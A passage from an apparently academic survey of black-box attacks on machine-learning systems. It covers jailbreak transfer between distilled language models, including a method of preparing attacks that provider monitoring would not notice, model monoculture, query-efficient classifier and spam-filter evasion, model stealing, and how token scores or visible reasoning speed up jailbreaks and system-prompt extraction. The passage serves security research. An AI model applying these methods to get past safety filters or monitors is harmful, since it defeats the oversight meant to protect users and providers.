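In the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, with both the fixed set of prompts and new GCG suffixes. This is better evidence of cause than the comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. The method also never sends the teacher a harmful request, so a provider that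 watches only for harmful requests wouldn't notice the preparation.

It is hard to know how many developers train on a competitor's answers. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could be led to identify themselves as another developer's, and scored how closely models' answers resembled GPT-4o's on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 of another version of GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74. They conclude that most well-known models of the time, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao, showed a high degree of distillation. These measures are indirect, since a model can also pick up ChatGPT's style and name from conversations posted on the web.

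Distillation may pass on training data as well as style. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher recites parts of its training data, a student that learns from the teacher's answers is exposed to that data too. An attacker with the student's weights might then learn something about D as well as about the target's behavior.

A student doesn't necessarily acquire its teacher's resistance to attack, however. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of unsafe requests, the student gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time on average, and the teacher never did. They were almost equally safe by that measure, but GCG found successful suffixes for the student within a few steps and had difficulty finding them for the teacher. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical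 LLMs* (2025) similarly describes a student that kept its teacher's medical knowledge but lost its safety behavior.

These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, who found that distillation makes an attack on the student more likely to work on the teacher. The student can still have many weaknesses that the teacher lacks. An attacker who copies a well-defended model may therefore find many jailbreaks that work on the copy, most of which fail on the target.

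### Similar answers and similar weaknesses

Several studies from 2025 found that models from different developers give similar answers. Kim and colleagues compared the responses of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option, or a correct one that the answer key marks wrong, would attract most good models.

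Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models and compared the responses using embeddings. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. They named shared data pipelines and training on synthetic text as possible explanations, but said the causes were unclear.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same prompt will look alike on this measure. Even when answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, the original study's main threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the similarity. Determining how much of the rest is specific to language models would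 require a set of human answers for comparison.

The larger problem for an attacker is that similar answers to ordinary questions don't imply similar responses to a jailbreak, as the student of Llama-2-7B-Chat showed. Membership in the same model family doesn't reliably predict transfer either. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as a surrogate, their prompts succeeded 50.2% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B but only 35.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model from the surrogate's own family. They caution that their results don't show that family similarity causes transfer.

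### Separating shared data from shared alignment

Meade and colleagues tested models that differed in both pretraining and alignment method, so their results can't show which difference made some of the models resist. Chang and colleagues varied the data and the run but used only one alignment method. An experiment that varied both pretraining and alignment method could separate their effects.

Researchers would take two pretraining collections and train three models of the same size and architecture on each. They would then align a copy of each of these six models with preference training and another by imitation of example responses, using the same harmful requests and preferred answers for both. With two seeds for each alignment run, this makes 24 models. The comparison would use only pairs from separate pretraining runs, since models from the same run resemble each other for other reasons:

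| Pair | Same data | Same alignment method | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shared | Yes | Yes | r₁₁ |
| Data shared | Yes | No | r₁₀ |
| Method shared | No | Yes | r₀₁ |
| Neither shared | No | No | r₀₀ |

The difference r₁₀ − r₀₀ measures what shared data adds, and r₀₁ − r₀₀ measures what a shared alignment method adds. If r₁₁ is higher than r₀₀ plus both gains, the data and the method reinforce each other. A second version could keep the method fixed and change the preference data.

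The researchers would also need to make new jailbreaks on each model and try them on the others. Correlations on a fixed set of prompts show whether models share known weaknesses, but an attacker can search for new ones. And if preference training made a model refuse nearly everything, its refusal rates would vary too little between prompts for a correlation to mean much.

### Monoculture

If models share weaknesses, an attack on one threatens many. Similarly, one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop variety. In 2003, the security researcher Daniel Geer and colleagues applied this argument to software, warning that when most computers run Microsoft's operating system, one flaw can expose most of them.

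When many firms use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, they can all overlook the same good candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this shared use can lower the average quality of the firms' decisions, even if nothing unexpected goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment.

Using models from several suppliers may not add much diversity. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, around 20% got none.

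Diversity can also reduce quality. In the same study, more accurate models made more similar errors, so an organization that insists on models with different errors may have to accept less accurate ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a monoculture can match or beat a mixture if every firm uses the same system and that system combines many algorithms. In its simulations, this arrangement did best, with a mixture close behind and a single ordinary algorithm last. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare. These studies concern hiring, where nobody is searching for an input that defeats the algorithm.

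The value of diversity among models depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose ten companies each run a model, and a new jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on any one of them. If the models are identical, the jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on all ten and a 90% chance of working on none. If they fail independently, it almost never works on all ten, but the chance that it works on at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In both cases, it works on one model on average.

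Diversity among models therefore helps an attacker who wants only one harmful answer, and each model still has to withstand attack on its own. Diversity is a better defense against an attacker who needs many successes, such as one who plants malicious text on a web page that many companies' assistants will read. It can also help within a single service if an attack has to get past both a main model and a separate filter. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that a company should look first for a filter from a different pretraining run, since two models fine-tuned from the same base model may share many weaknesses.

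## Query complexity of evading a classifier

An attacker can use a similar model to choose which inputs to try, but has to query the target to learn how it behaves. Query complexity is the number of queries an attacker needs to reach a stated goal, as a function of problem size. For a spam filter, the size is mainly the number of words the filter counts. Lowd and Meek posed the problem for evasion in 2005, and later researchers built on their definitions.

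### Membership queries and adversarial cost

Lowd and Meek's spammer doesn't know the filter's weights but can send membership queries, where the attacker submits an input and learns only which of two classes the classifier assigns it. The spammer also starts with one blocked message and one that gets through, both of which are easy to get. Lowd and Meek assume that the spammer knows the features and can build a message with any combination of them, which they call an idealization.

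The spammer has an ideal message, x⁰, which makes the best sales pitch. The adversarial cost of any other message x is what the spammer loses by sending it instead. In the linear version,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features are words, the cost is the number of words the spammer adds or removes. The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any message that gets through:

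MAC = min a(x), over all x that the filter classifies as legitimate

The spammer wants a message that gets through at this cost, or at no more than k times this cost. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable if some algorithm always finds such a message in polynomially many queries. "Polynomially many" means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages. With n = 100 features, n² is 10,000 queries, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, is about 10³⁰.

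The difficulty depends on the cost function as well as the classifier. If every message that got through were equally good for the spammer, they would need no queries, because they already have one. Some classifiers can't be searched efficiently. If a filter lets through only two messages and the spammer has the higher-cost one, the filter's answers don't help locate the other, so the spammer can find it only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages.

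### Linear classifiers

Lowd and Meek's first algorithm works on linear classifiers whose features can vary continuously:

1. Start with the blocked input and change its features one at a time to match the legitimate one. At some point the verdict changes, which takes at most n queries and reveals a feature with a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search, halving the range each time, until the input is almost exactly on the boundary. Then move it a known distance away.
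3. For every other feature, find how far it has to move to change the verdict. The larger the weight, the shorter the move, so these distances give the relative weights.
4. Return to the ideal input and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the input gets through.

The last step needs to change only one feature because the features' effects on the score add up. Suppose the ideal input scores 8 points too high. Feature A has weight 6 and costs 2 per unit, so changing it removes 3 points per unit of cost. Feature B has weight 4 and costs 1 per unit, so changing it removes 4 points per unit of cost. Changing B by 2 units removes all 8 points at a cost of 2, and any mixture of A and B costs more. Lowd and Meek prove that this algorithm gets within a factor 1 + ε of the MAC, for any ε > 0, in polynomially many queries.

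The method fails for yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, because the spammer can't add a fraction of a word to land on the boundary. Even finding out which words matter is difficult. A word matters if adding or removing it changes the verdict on at least one message. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.5, while the threshold t and the weights of all the other words are whole numbers. The 0.5 word matters only if the weights of some combination of the others add up to exactly t. Looking for such a combination is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

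Lowd and Meek's second algorithm avoids this difficulty by not learning the weights. It starts with the legitimate message and reduces the number of differences between that message and the ideal one. It first tries to remove each difference, then to replace two differences with a single new one. It keeps a step only if the message still gets through, and stops when no step works.

For example, a filter might give "pills" a weight of +3, "free" +2, "meeting" −2 and "thanks" −1, and block any message whose total exceeds 2. The ideal message contains "pills" and "free" and scores 5. The legitimate message contains "meeting" and "thanks" and scores −3. It differs from the ideal message by four changes, with two words removed and two added.

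| Query | Words in the message | Total | Verdict | Changes after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put "pills" back | pills, meeting, thanks | 0 | Legitimate | 3 |
| Put "free" back | pills, free, meeting, thanks | 2 | Legitimate | 2 |
| Take out "meeting" | pills, free, thanks | 4 | Spam | 2 |
| Take out "thanks" | pills, free, meeting | 3 | Spam | 2 |
| Remove "free" instead of adding two words | pills | 3 | Spam | 2 |
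| Remove "pills" instead of adding two words | free | 2 | Legitimate | 1 |

The spammer sees the verdicts but not the totals. After six queries, the only change still in place is removing "pills", and undoing it would restore the ideal message, which the filter blocks. In this case the algorithm has found the minimum.

In general, the algorithm guarantees a set of changes at most twice as large as the smallest set that works. Suppose it stopped at ten changes although a different set of four would have been enough. At least one of the four must provide a quarter or more of the necessary drop in score. Any nine of the ten must provide less than the full drop, since otherwise the algorithm would have undone the tenth. Eight of those nine form four pairs, so at least one pair must provide less than a quarter of the drop. Replacing that pair with the strong change from the set of four would have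 worked, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

The guarantee holds only if every change costs the same. In the example, the algorithm removed the name of the product. If that cost the spammer 5 and every other change cost 1, the last step would have raised the total cost from 2, the minimum, to 5.

### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the second algorithm on two linear filters that used almost 290,000 features and were trained on the 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, whose weights are set to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Each blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

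The simulated spammer could use only words from a list. The longest list had 23,000 English dictionary words. One shorter list had the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, and another had 1,000 words chosen at random. For each filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran the algorithm 1,000 times, each time starting from one spam message and one legitimate message. They sped it up by remembering changes that could never help and by testing far fewer pairs.

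| Filter | Word list | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 commonest | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 commonest | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |
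| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 |

The median number of changes was 11% to 17% above the minimum, depending on the filter and list, and no result was more than 50% above it. The maximum entropy filter had more words with large weights, so a spammer needed fewer changes to get past it and had fewer to sort through.

These figures exclude failed runs, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. In the failed runs, the spammer never found two messages that differed in one word and received different verdicts. The spammer could change only the body of the email, and other features sometimes decided the verdict regardless of the body. Lowd and Meek expected a spammer could usually succeed by starting from a different pair of emails, but those extra attempts would also take queries. If failures are counted as needing more queries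 than any success, the median for naive Bayes rises to about the 60th percentile of the successful runs.

### Prior knowledge in place of queries

Testing the 1,000 most common words took about a tenth as many queries as testing the full dictionary. Testing 1,000 random words took slightly fewer still, so the saving came from the shorter list rather than from knowing which words people use in email. However, the spammer had to change more words per message, because the short lists left out many of the most effective ones.

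*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* gives better evidence that knowledge can replace queries. Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who looks for a list of good words, which the filter associates with legitimate mail, to disguise many different messages. They measured how many of these words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

A spammer who adds random dictionary words does worse than one who adds nothing, because so much spam already contained random words that the filter had learned to treat them as evidence of spam. Adding common English words helps a little. Choosing words that are frequent in one public collection, such as news articles, and rare in another, such as an archive of spam, helps much more. A naive Bayes filter calculates its weights from almost the same comparison. With the filter's own training data and settings, the spammer could calculate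 the exact weights without any queries.

A spammer who can send queries starts by finding a message that the filter only just blocks. They add each dictionary word to it in turn, and any word that gets the message through is a good one. To find the best words, they add a spammy word as a counterweight and see which good words still outweigh it. The results for the naive Bayes filter were:

| How the spammer chose words | Queries | Words needed |
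|---|---|---|
| Commonest words in online discussion groups | 0 | 898 |
| Words more frequent in news than in spam | 0 | 112 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,083 | 59 |
| Best good words found by testing | 61,982 | 29 |

The spam archive and the news articles together saved the spammer almost 800 words per message without any queries. The first 3,083 queries then saved 53 more, and the next 59,000 or so saved only 30. Lowd and Meek suggest combining the methods by using public text to choose which words to test. Recent jailbreaks that use an open-weight surrogate to choose their queries apply the same idea.

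### Evasion without learning the boundary

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for continuous features first recovers the filter's weights, then uses them to evade it. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010; journal version 2012) showed that an attacker can find a nearly minimal evasion without recovering the weights. They call this near-optimal evasion.

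The results cover two-class classifiers in which at least one class is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the class stays inside it. A linear classifier qualifies because both of its classes are convex. A detector that accepts network traffic within a certain distance of normal and flags everything else also qualifies, because the accepted region is a ball.

When the malicious class is convex and the cost is the weighted sum of the changes, as in Lowd and Meek's formula, an attacker can find out whether any evasion costs C or less with 2D queries, where D is the number of features. Each query raises or lowers one feature by the amount that costs C. If the classifier blocks all 2D inputs, it must also block every weighted average of them, because the blocked region is convex. Those averages include every input that costs C or less, so no evasion exists at that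 cost or below. If one of the 2D inputs gets through, it is an evasion that costs C.

This test lets the attacker find the minimum cost by binary search. They keep a lower and an upper bound on the cost, test the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), and replace one bound. The ratio of upper to lower bound becomes its own square root at each step. Suppose that the bounds start at 1 and 16 and that the true minimum is 6:

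| Step | Cost tested | Result | New bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | None gets through | 4.00 to 16.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 | One gets through | 4.00 to 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5.66 | None gets through | 5.66 to 8.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 6.73 | One gets through | 5.66 to 6.73 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 6.17 | One gets through | 5.66 to 6.17 | 1.09 |

The number of steps needed to get from an initial ratio G to within a factor 1 + ε is

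L = log₂( log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up

With G = 16 and ε = 0.1, the search takes log₂(4/0.1375) ≈ 4.86 steps, which rounds up to 5. Each step takes up to 2D queries, so with D = 100 features the search takes at most 1,000 queries. The attacker finds an input whose adversarial cost is at most 10% above the minimum, but learns almost nothing about the rest of the boundary.

Nelson and colleagues also describe a version that searches in one direction for several steps before checking the others. Its worst case grows as √L × D instead of L × D, which improves on Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers. The improvement matters only when high precision is needed. By Nelson and colleagues' formulas, the new version takes up to 1,405 queries in the example above, but with ten steps, which bring the ratio within 0.3%, it takes up to 1,810, compared with 2,000 for the simple version.

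No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because any method needs at least D queries. With fewer, the attacker leaves some direction unexplored, and an evasion that changes the input only slightly could lie in that direction without contradicting any of the classifier's answers.

If the legitimate class is the convex one, testing the 2D inputs is not enough, because the best evasion may mix many features. In the same paper, Nelson and colleagues adapt a randomized method for this case. It takes a number of queries roughly proportional to D⁵, which is polynomial but equals ten billion for 100 features.

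The second result changes only the cost function. Suppose the malicious class is convex, but the attacker measures cost as ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 100 features by 0.1 each costs 10 under the sum and only 1 under this measure, so the cheapest evasion can lie in almost any direction. Nelson and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least

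( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 100 features, this is about 1.3 million queries to get within a factor of 2 of the minimum and about 2 × 10³⁷ to get within 10%. A defender can't rely on these numbers, because they describe the hardest classifier in the family and an attacker may be satisfied with a more expensive evasion.

In *Classifier Evasion*, a list of open problems, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues compare evasion with reverse engineering, in which the attacker reconstructs the classifier's whole decision boundary. Both take the same number of queries for linear classifiers, but for convex classes in general, reverse engineering can take exponentially many even when evasion takes few.

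### Lower bounds from uncertainty about the training data

The bounds above concern the worst-case classifier in a family, but ordinary training produces a typical one, which may be easier to evade. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) therefore ask how many queries an attacker needs when the training data are random. They treat black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries.

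Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the true label of every input and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. This is close to Biggio and Roli's surrogate-data case. The attacker sends queries, then must commit to a rule for altering inputs without further access to the target. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker, with at least 99% probability, cause at least half as many errors as a fully informed attacker could.

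An attacker who knew both the training algorithm and the training examples would need no queries if the algorithm involved no randomness. The attacker could train an identical classifier and plan the whole attack on it.

The lower bound comes from counting. After q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can have seen at most 2^q different sequences, so they can choose among at most 2^q attacks. Let s be the largest share of the possible classifiers against which any single attack works well enough. All the attacks together then cover a share of at most 2^q × s, and this has to reach 0.99:

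q ≥ log₂(0.99/s)

If no single attack works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs at least 20 queries, which is few for such a varied set of classifiers. For the bound to reach 1,000 queries, the share s would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Głuch and Urbanke find a strong lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In a simple two-dimensional task, an attacker needs at least a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to do nearly as well as a fully informed attacker. Each part of the decision boundary depends only on nearby examples, so learning about one part reveals little about the others. For a type of neural network that separates points on two concentric spheres, the lower bound is proportional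 to the number of dimensions.

These results suggest that linear classifiers and neural networks in general may be much less secure by this measure than nearest-neighbor classifiers. But the proofs cover only artificial tasks, and finding a rule that works across many inputs is a more demanding goal than finding a single message, as in Lowd and Meek.

### Randomized classifiers

A defender can also try to make the answers less informative by randomizing them, most simply by giving the wrong answer with a fixed probability. Lowd and Meek thought this would achieve little, since an attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. The attacker then needs five times as many queries, but the defender misclassifies 10% more of everyone's mail.

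Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, study a defender who trains two classifiers and chooses between them at random for each input. They first prove that if the defender could learn a single classifier efficiently from examples, an attacker can reverse engineer it efficiently too. The attacker collects ordinary inputs, records the labels the classifier gives them, and trains on this data with the same type of algorithm the defender used. The attacker's task is easier than the defender's in one respect, because some classifier of the same type as the defender's is certain to fit the labels perfectly.

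The result uses a different measure of success from Nelson and colleagues' theorems, though it sounds more general. The attacker's copy has to agree with the original on almost all ordinary inputs, but an evasion may be an unusual input on which the two could still disagree.

With two classifiers, the attacker can't copy the mixture exactly. Let Δ be the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree, and let p be the probability that the defender uses the first. The best single copy is wrong on a share

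Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

which is largest when p is one half. If the attacker then designs an input to get past one of the two classifiers, it succeeds whenever the defender uses that one, and with probability 1 − Δ when the defender uses the other. With p at one half, the overall success rate is 1 − Δ/2.

Randomizing between two classifiers is a weak defense when both are good. If each is wrong on 2% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 4%, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Randomizing then at best lowers the success rate of a targeted attack from 100% to 98%. In experiments with email from Enron, Vorobeychik and Li trained two classifiers on separate sets of features. Randomizing between them made reverse engineering less accurate, but the advantage faded as the training set grew and the classifiers became more alike.

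They conclude that a defender facing targeted attacks should use the two classifiers equally often, even if one is more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the defender should usually use only the more accurate one. An attacker who finds an input that gets past both classifiers always succeeds.

Dritsoula (2017) criticized earlier proposals for randomized classifiers because they lacked a formal argument for randomizing. In later work on the contest between attacker and defender, *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) derive a defense that they interpret as a classifier with a randomized operating point, like a spam filter whose threshold varies at random. This work does not settle how many extra queries an attacker needs when the classifier is randomized, which *Classifier Evasion*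 had listed as an open problem.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

**A known cost function.** Lowd and Meek's spammer knows the cost of every message before sending it. Someone trying to jailbreak a language model usually doesn't mind how far a prompt departs from its original wording, and a GCG suffix can be gibberish. But changing the prompt can make the response less useful, and the attacker finds that out only by reading it. They therefore can't order prompts by cost and search between a lower and an upper bound. Ignoring cost doesn't help, because any harmless question that the model answers would then count as a successful evasion.

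Nelson and colleagues' search assumes a fixed, deterministic classifier, so one blocked input permanently rules out that direction at that distance from the attacker's preferred input. A refusal from a language model rules out much less, because the model's responses are partly random. *DoubtProbe* therefore defines success as a probability over the model's random choices. Randomness makes it harder to learn which inputs the model refuses, but it also helps an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, since a prompt that usually fails may be enough. If a prompt works 20% of the time, an attacker needs 14 attempts for at least a 95% chance that it works once.

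Some researchers keep the older assumption for convenience. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* treats the model as fixed and scores each response as 0 or 1 so it can use standard algorithms for choosing among jailbreaks. The assumption is more realistic for a separate filter model that always returns the same label for the same text. Even then, the texts it blocks may not form a convex set.

The provider may also update the target between queries. Lowd and Meek found that retraining was the only effective defense against their good word attacks. The attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on disguised messages, the filters blocked about as much as they had before any attack. The test used the old word lists, so it doesn't show how quickly a spammer could have found new ones.

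A spam filter has a boundary because it puts every message in one of two classes. A language model has no such boundary until someone decides which responses count as harmful, and judges can disagree about this, as they did in Tan and colleagues' test of GCG. The number of queries a jailbreak takes therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. The text of a response can also give an attacker more information than a yes or no would. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports that seeing a model's reasoning or token scores cut the typical number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens.

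## How much each answer reveals

How much a black-box attacker learns from a query depends on what the answer shows. Imagine an attacker who tries two wordings of a harmful request. Both fail, and the attacker wants to know which came closer to working:

| Kind of feedback | What the attacker might see |
|---|---|
| A flag | "Blocked" both times |
| A refusal with reasons | The first refusal objects to the whole topic, the second only to one detail |
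| Full text | The first reply is a flat refusal, while the second answers a harmless part of the request |
| Token probabilities | An agreeing first word had a probability of 0.1% after the first wording and 4% after the second |
| Visible reasoning | The text before the reply describes the first request as clearly harmful and the second as borderline |

The rows run roughly from least to most informative. The flag is hard-label feedback, and token probabilities are score feedback.

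Information theory measures such differences in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a prompt gets through with probability p, the flag carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is one half, but only 0.08 when the filter blocks 99% of what the attacker sends. Attackers can still work with so little, and a 2026 attack got past deployed filters using nothing but flags. A long reply contains far more bits, but most of them have nothing to do with why a request failed.

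### Copying a model with and without confidence values

In 2016, Amazon, Google and other companies let customers train small models and query them through an API. Most of these services returned a confidence value with each predicted label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measured how much these values helped someone trying to copy the model.

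Their simplest target was logistic regression, which computes its confidence p from the weights w and a constant β:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), so ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries reveal them all. For example, if a filter with one feature returns 0.119 for x = 0, then β = −2. If it returns 0.731 for x = 1, then w + β = 1, so w = 3. An attacker who sees only labels learns from the same two queries that the boundary lies between 0 and 1. They need about ten more queries to locate it to three decimal places, and even then they know only the ratio of β to w.

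Tramèr and colleagues needed the following average numbers of queries:

| Target | With confidence values | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression with more classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The label-only figure for two classes comes from Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features. Another method, which repeatedly retrained the copy and queried inputs near its decision boundary, took 827 queries to match the target on over 99% of inputs. The label-only copies of neural networks also agreed with their targets on fewer test inputs than the other copies did, about 99% compared with more than 99.9%.

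Rounding the confidence values was a weak defense. Values rounded to four or five decimal places helped the attacker as much as full-precision values, and even two decimal places left the attack far more effective than labels alone. Confidence values also helped the attacker against decision trees, which have no such equations to solve. The exact value often identified the path an input had taken through the tree, so the attacker could map the tree by changing one feature at a time.

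Tramèr and colleagues also tested live services, attacking only models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied a digit classifier on Amazon with 650 queries for $0.07, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. These models had at most a few thousand parameters, and the attacks needed roughly one query or more per parameter, so they wouldn't work on a whole language model.

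### Scores and labels in attacks on images

An attacker can fool a classifier without having a copy of it, but needs fewer queries if the classifier returns scores such as class probabilities. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, distinguished score-based attacks, which use these scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. They avoided the common term "oracle attack" because it doesn't specify what information the attacker uses.

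One decision-based attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise. It takes small random steps toward the original picture and keeps those that leave the label wrong. The final images were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks, but the search took 1.2 million predictions per image on average. A leading white-box attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations. The decision-based attack used most of its predictions to refine the image, and the changes became hard to see well before the search ended.

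*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gives a more direct comparison, because it varied the feedback from one image classifier. The attacker had to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label after small changes to the picture:

| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
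| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only attacker needed so many queries because they had to estimate a score from labels. They added random noise to an image many times and counted how often the model still returned the target label. An image well inside the target class keeps its label more often than one near the edge, so the count can guide the search.

These figures depend on the attack algorithms as well as the feedback. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) later made label-only attacks more efficient by better estimating the gradient's direction from labels. Hiding scores therefore may not always force attackers to make over 200 times as many queries, as it did in this experiment.

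### Bits per query in attacks on language models

Kaneko and Baldwin try to put all these kinds of feedback on one scale in *Bits Leaked per Query*. Let T be the fact the attacker wants to know and Z everything they see in one answer. The mutual information

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

is the attacker's uncertainty about T before the answer minus their average uncertainty after it. If T is equally likely to be yes or no, the attacker starts with one bit of uncertainty. If each answer leaves them 90% sure, 0.47 bits remain, and the answer has leaked 0.53 bits.

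The number of queries an attacker must send is at least the number of bits they need divided by the most bits an answer can leak. For example, a system prompt might contain a secret code that is equally likely to be any of 2²⁰ (about a million) values, so it holds 20 bits. If each answer leaks at most one bit, the attacker needs at least 20 queries to be certain of the code. If each leaks at most 0.01 bits, they need at least 2,000.

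The paper states its main bound in terms of ε, the probability of failure the attacker will accept:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

N is the number of queries, and I is the most that one answer can leak. Halving I doubles the minimum number of queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested this relation on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried jailbreaks, extracting a hidden system prompt, and recovering text that a model had supposedly unlearned, but tested GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only on jailbreaks. The attacker saw either the reply alone or the reply with token scores, reasoning, or both.

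Attacks typically took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the reply, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token scores, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the reasoning. The paper's conclusion describes a drop from thousands of queries to tens for jailbreaks, but the experiments stopped every attack at 2,000 queries. For attacks that adapted to the answers, the number of queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated leak per answer on all seven models. Attackers who only paraphrased the request gained little from extra feedback because they didn't use it. Making the models' output less random reduced the leak and raised the number of queries needed.

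The experiments support the general idea better than the exact formula. The formula fails when T is a yes-or-no fact that the model's answer reveals without error. One query is then enough, because a yes-or-no fact holds at most one bit however sure the attacker wants to be, but the formula requires ten queries when ε = 0.001 and I = 1.

For jailbreaks, T is whether the attack succeeded, which a moderation program decided from the reply. An attacker who can read the reply can largely see this too. The attacker's problem is to find a prompt that works, and the theorem doesn't describe that search. The proof therefore doesn't explain the inverse relation seen in the jailbreak data.

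The bound suits long secrets better. For a secret with K equally likely values, the paper derives

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

With a 1% chance of error, the code in the example needs at least 19 queries at one bit each, or 1,880 at 0.01 bits. This version of the bound assumes that the answers are equally informative and, given the secret, independent. But answers can become more informative as the attacker narrows the possibilities. Asking whether the code is one particular number yields about 0.00002 bits when a million codes remain and one bit when two remain. To be safe, a defender has to calculate the bound using the most that any answer could leak at any stage of the attack.

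Measuring the leak is also difficult. Kaneko and Baldwin used estimators designed to underestimate the mutual information. This makes the calculated minimum number of queries too high, so a defender who relied on that number would be overconfident.

Even a correct lower bound shows only that fewer queries can't be enough, not that any attack succeeds with that many or that an attacker will need them all. If a leaked document narrows the million codes to a thousand, the attacker needs only about 10 bits from the model. Someone who sends a jailbreak that worked on a similar model may succeed on the first attempt, before learning anything from the target.

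### Parameters from token probabilities

Token probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. The last layer of a language model turns a list of h internal numbers, g, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W g

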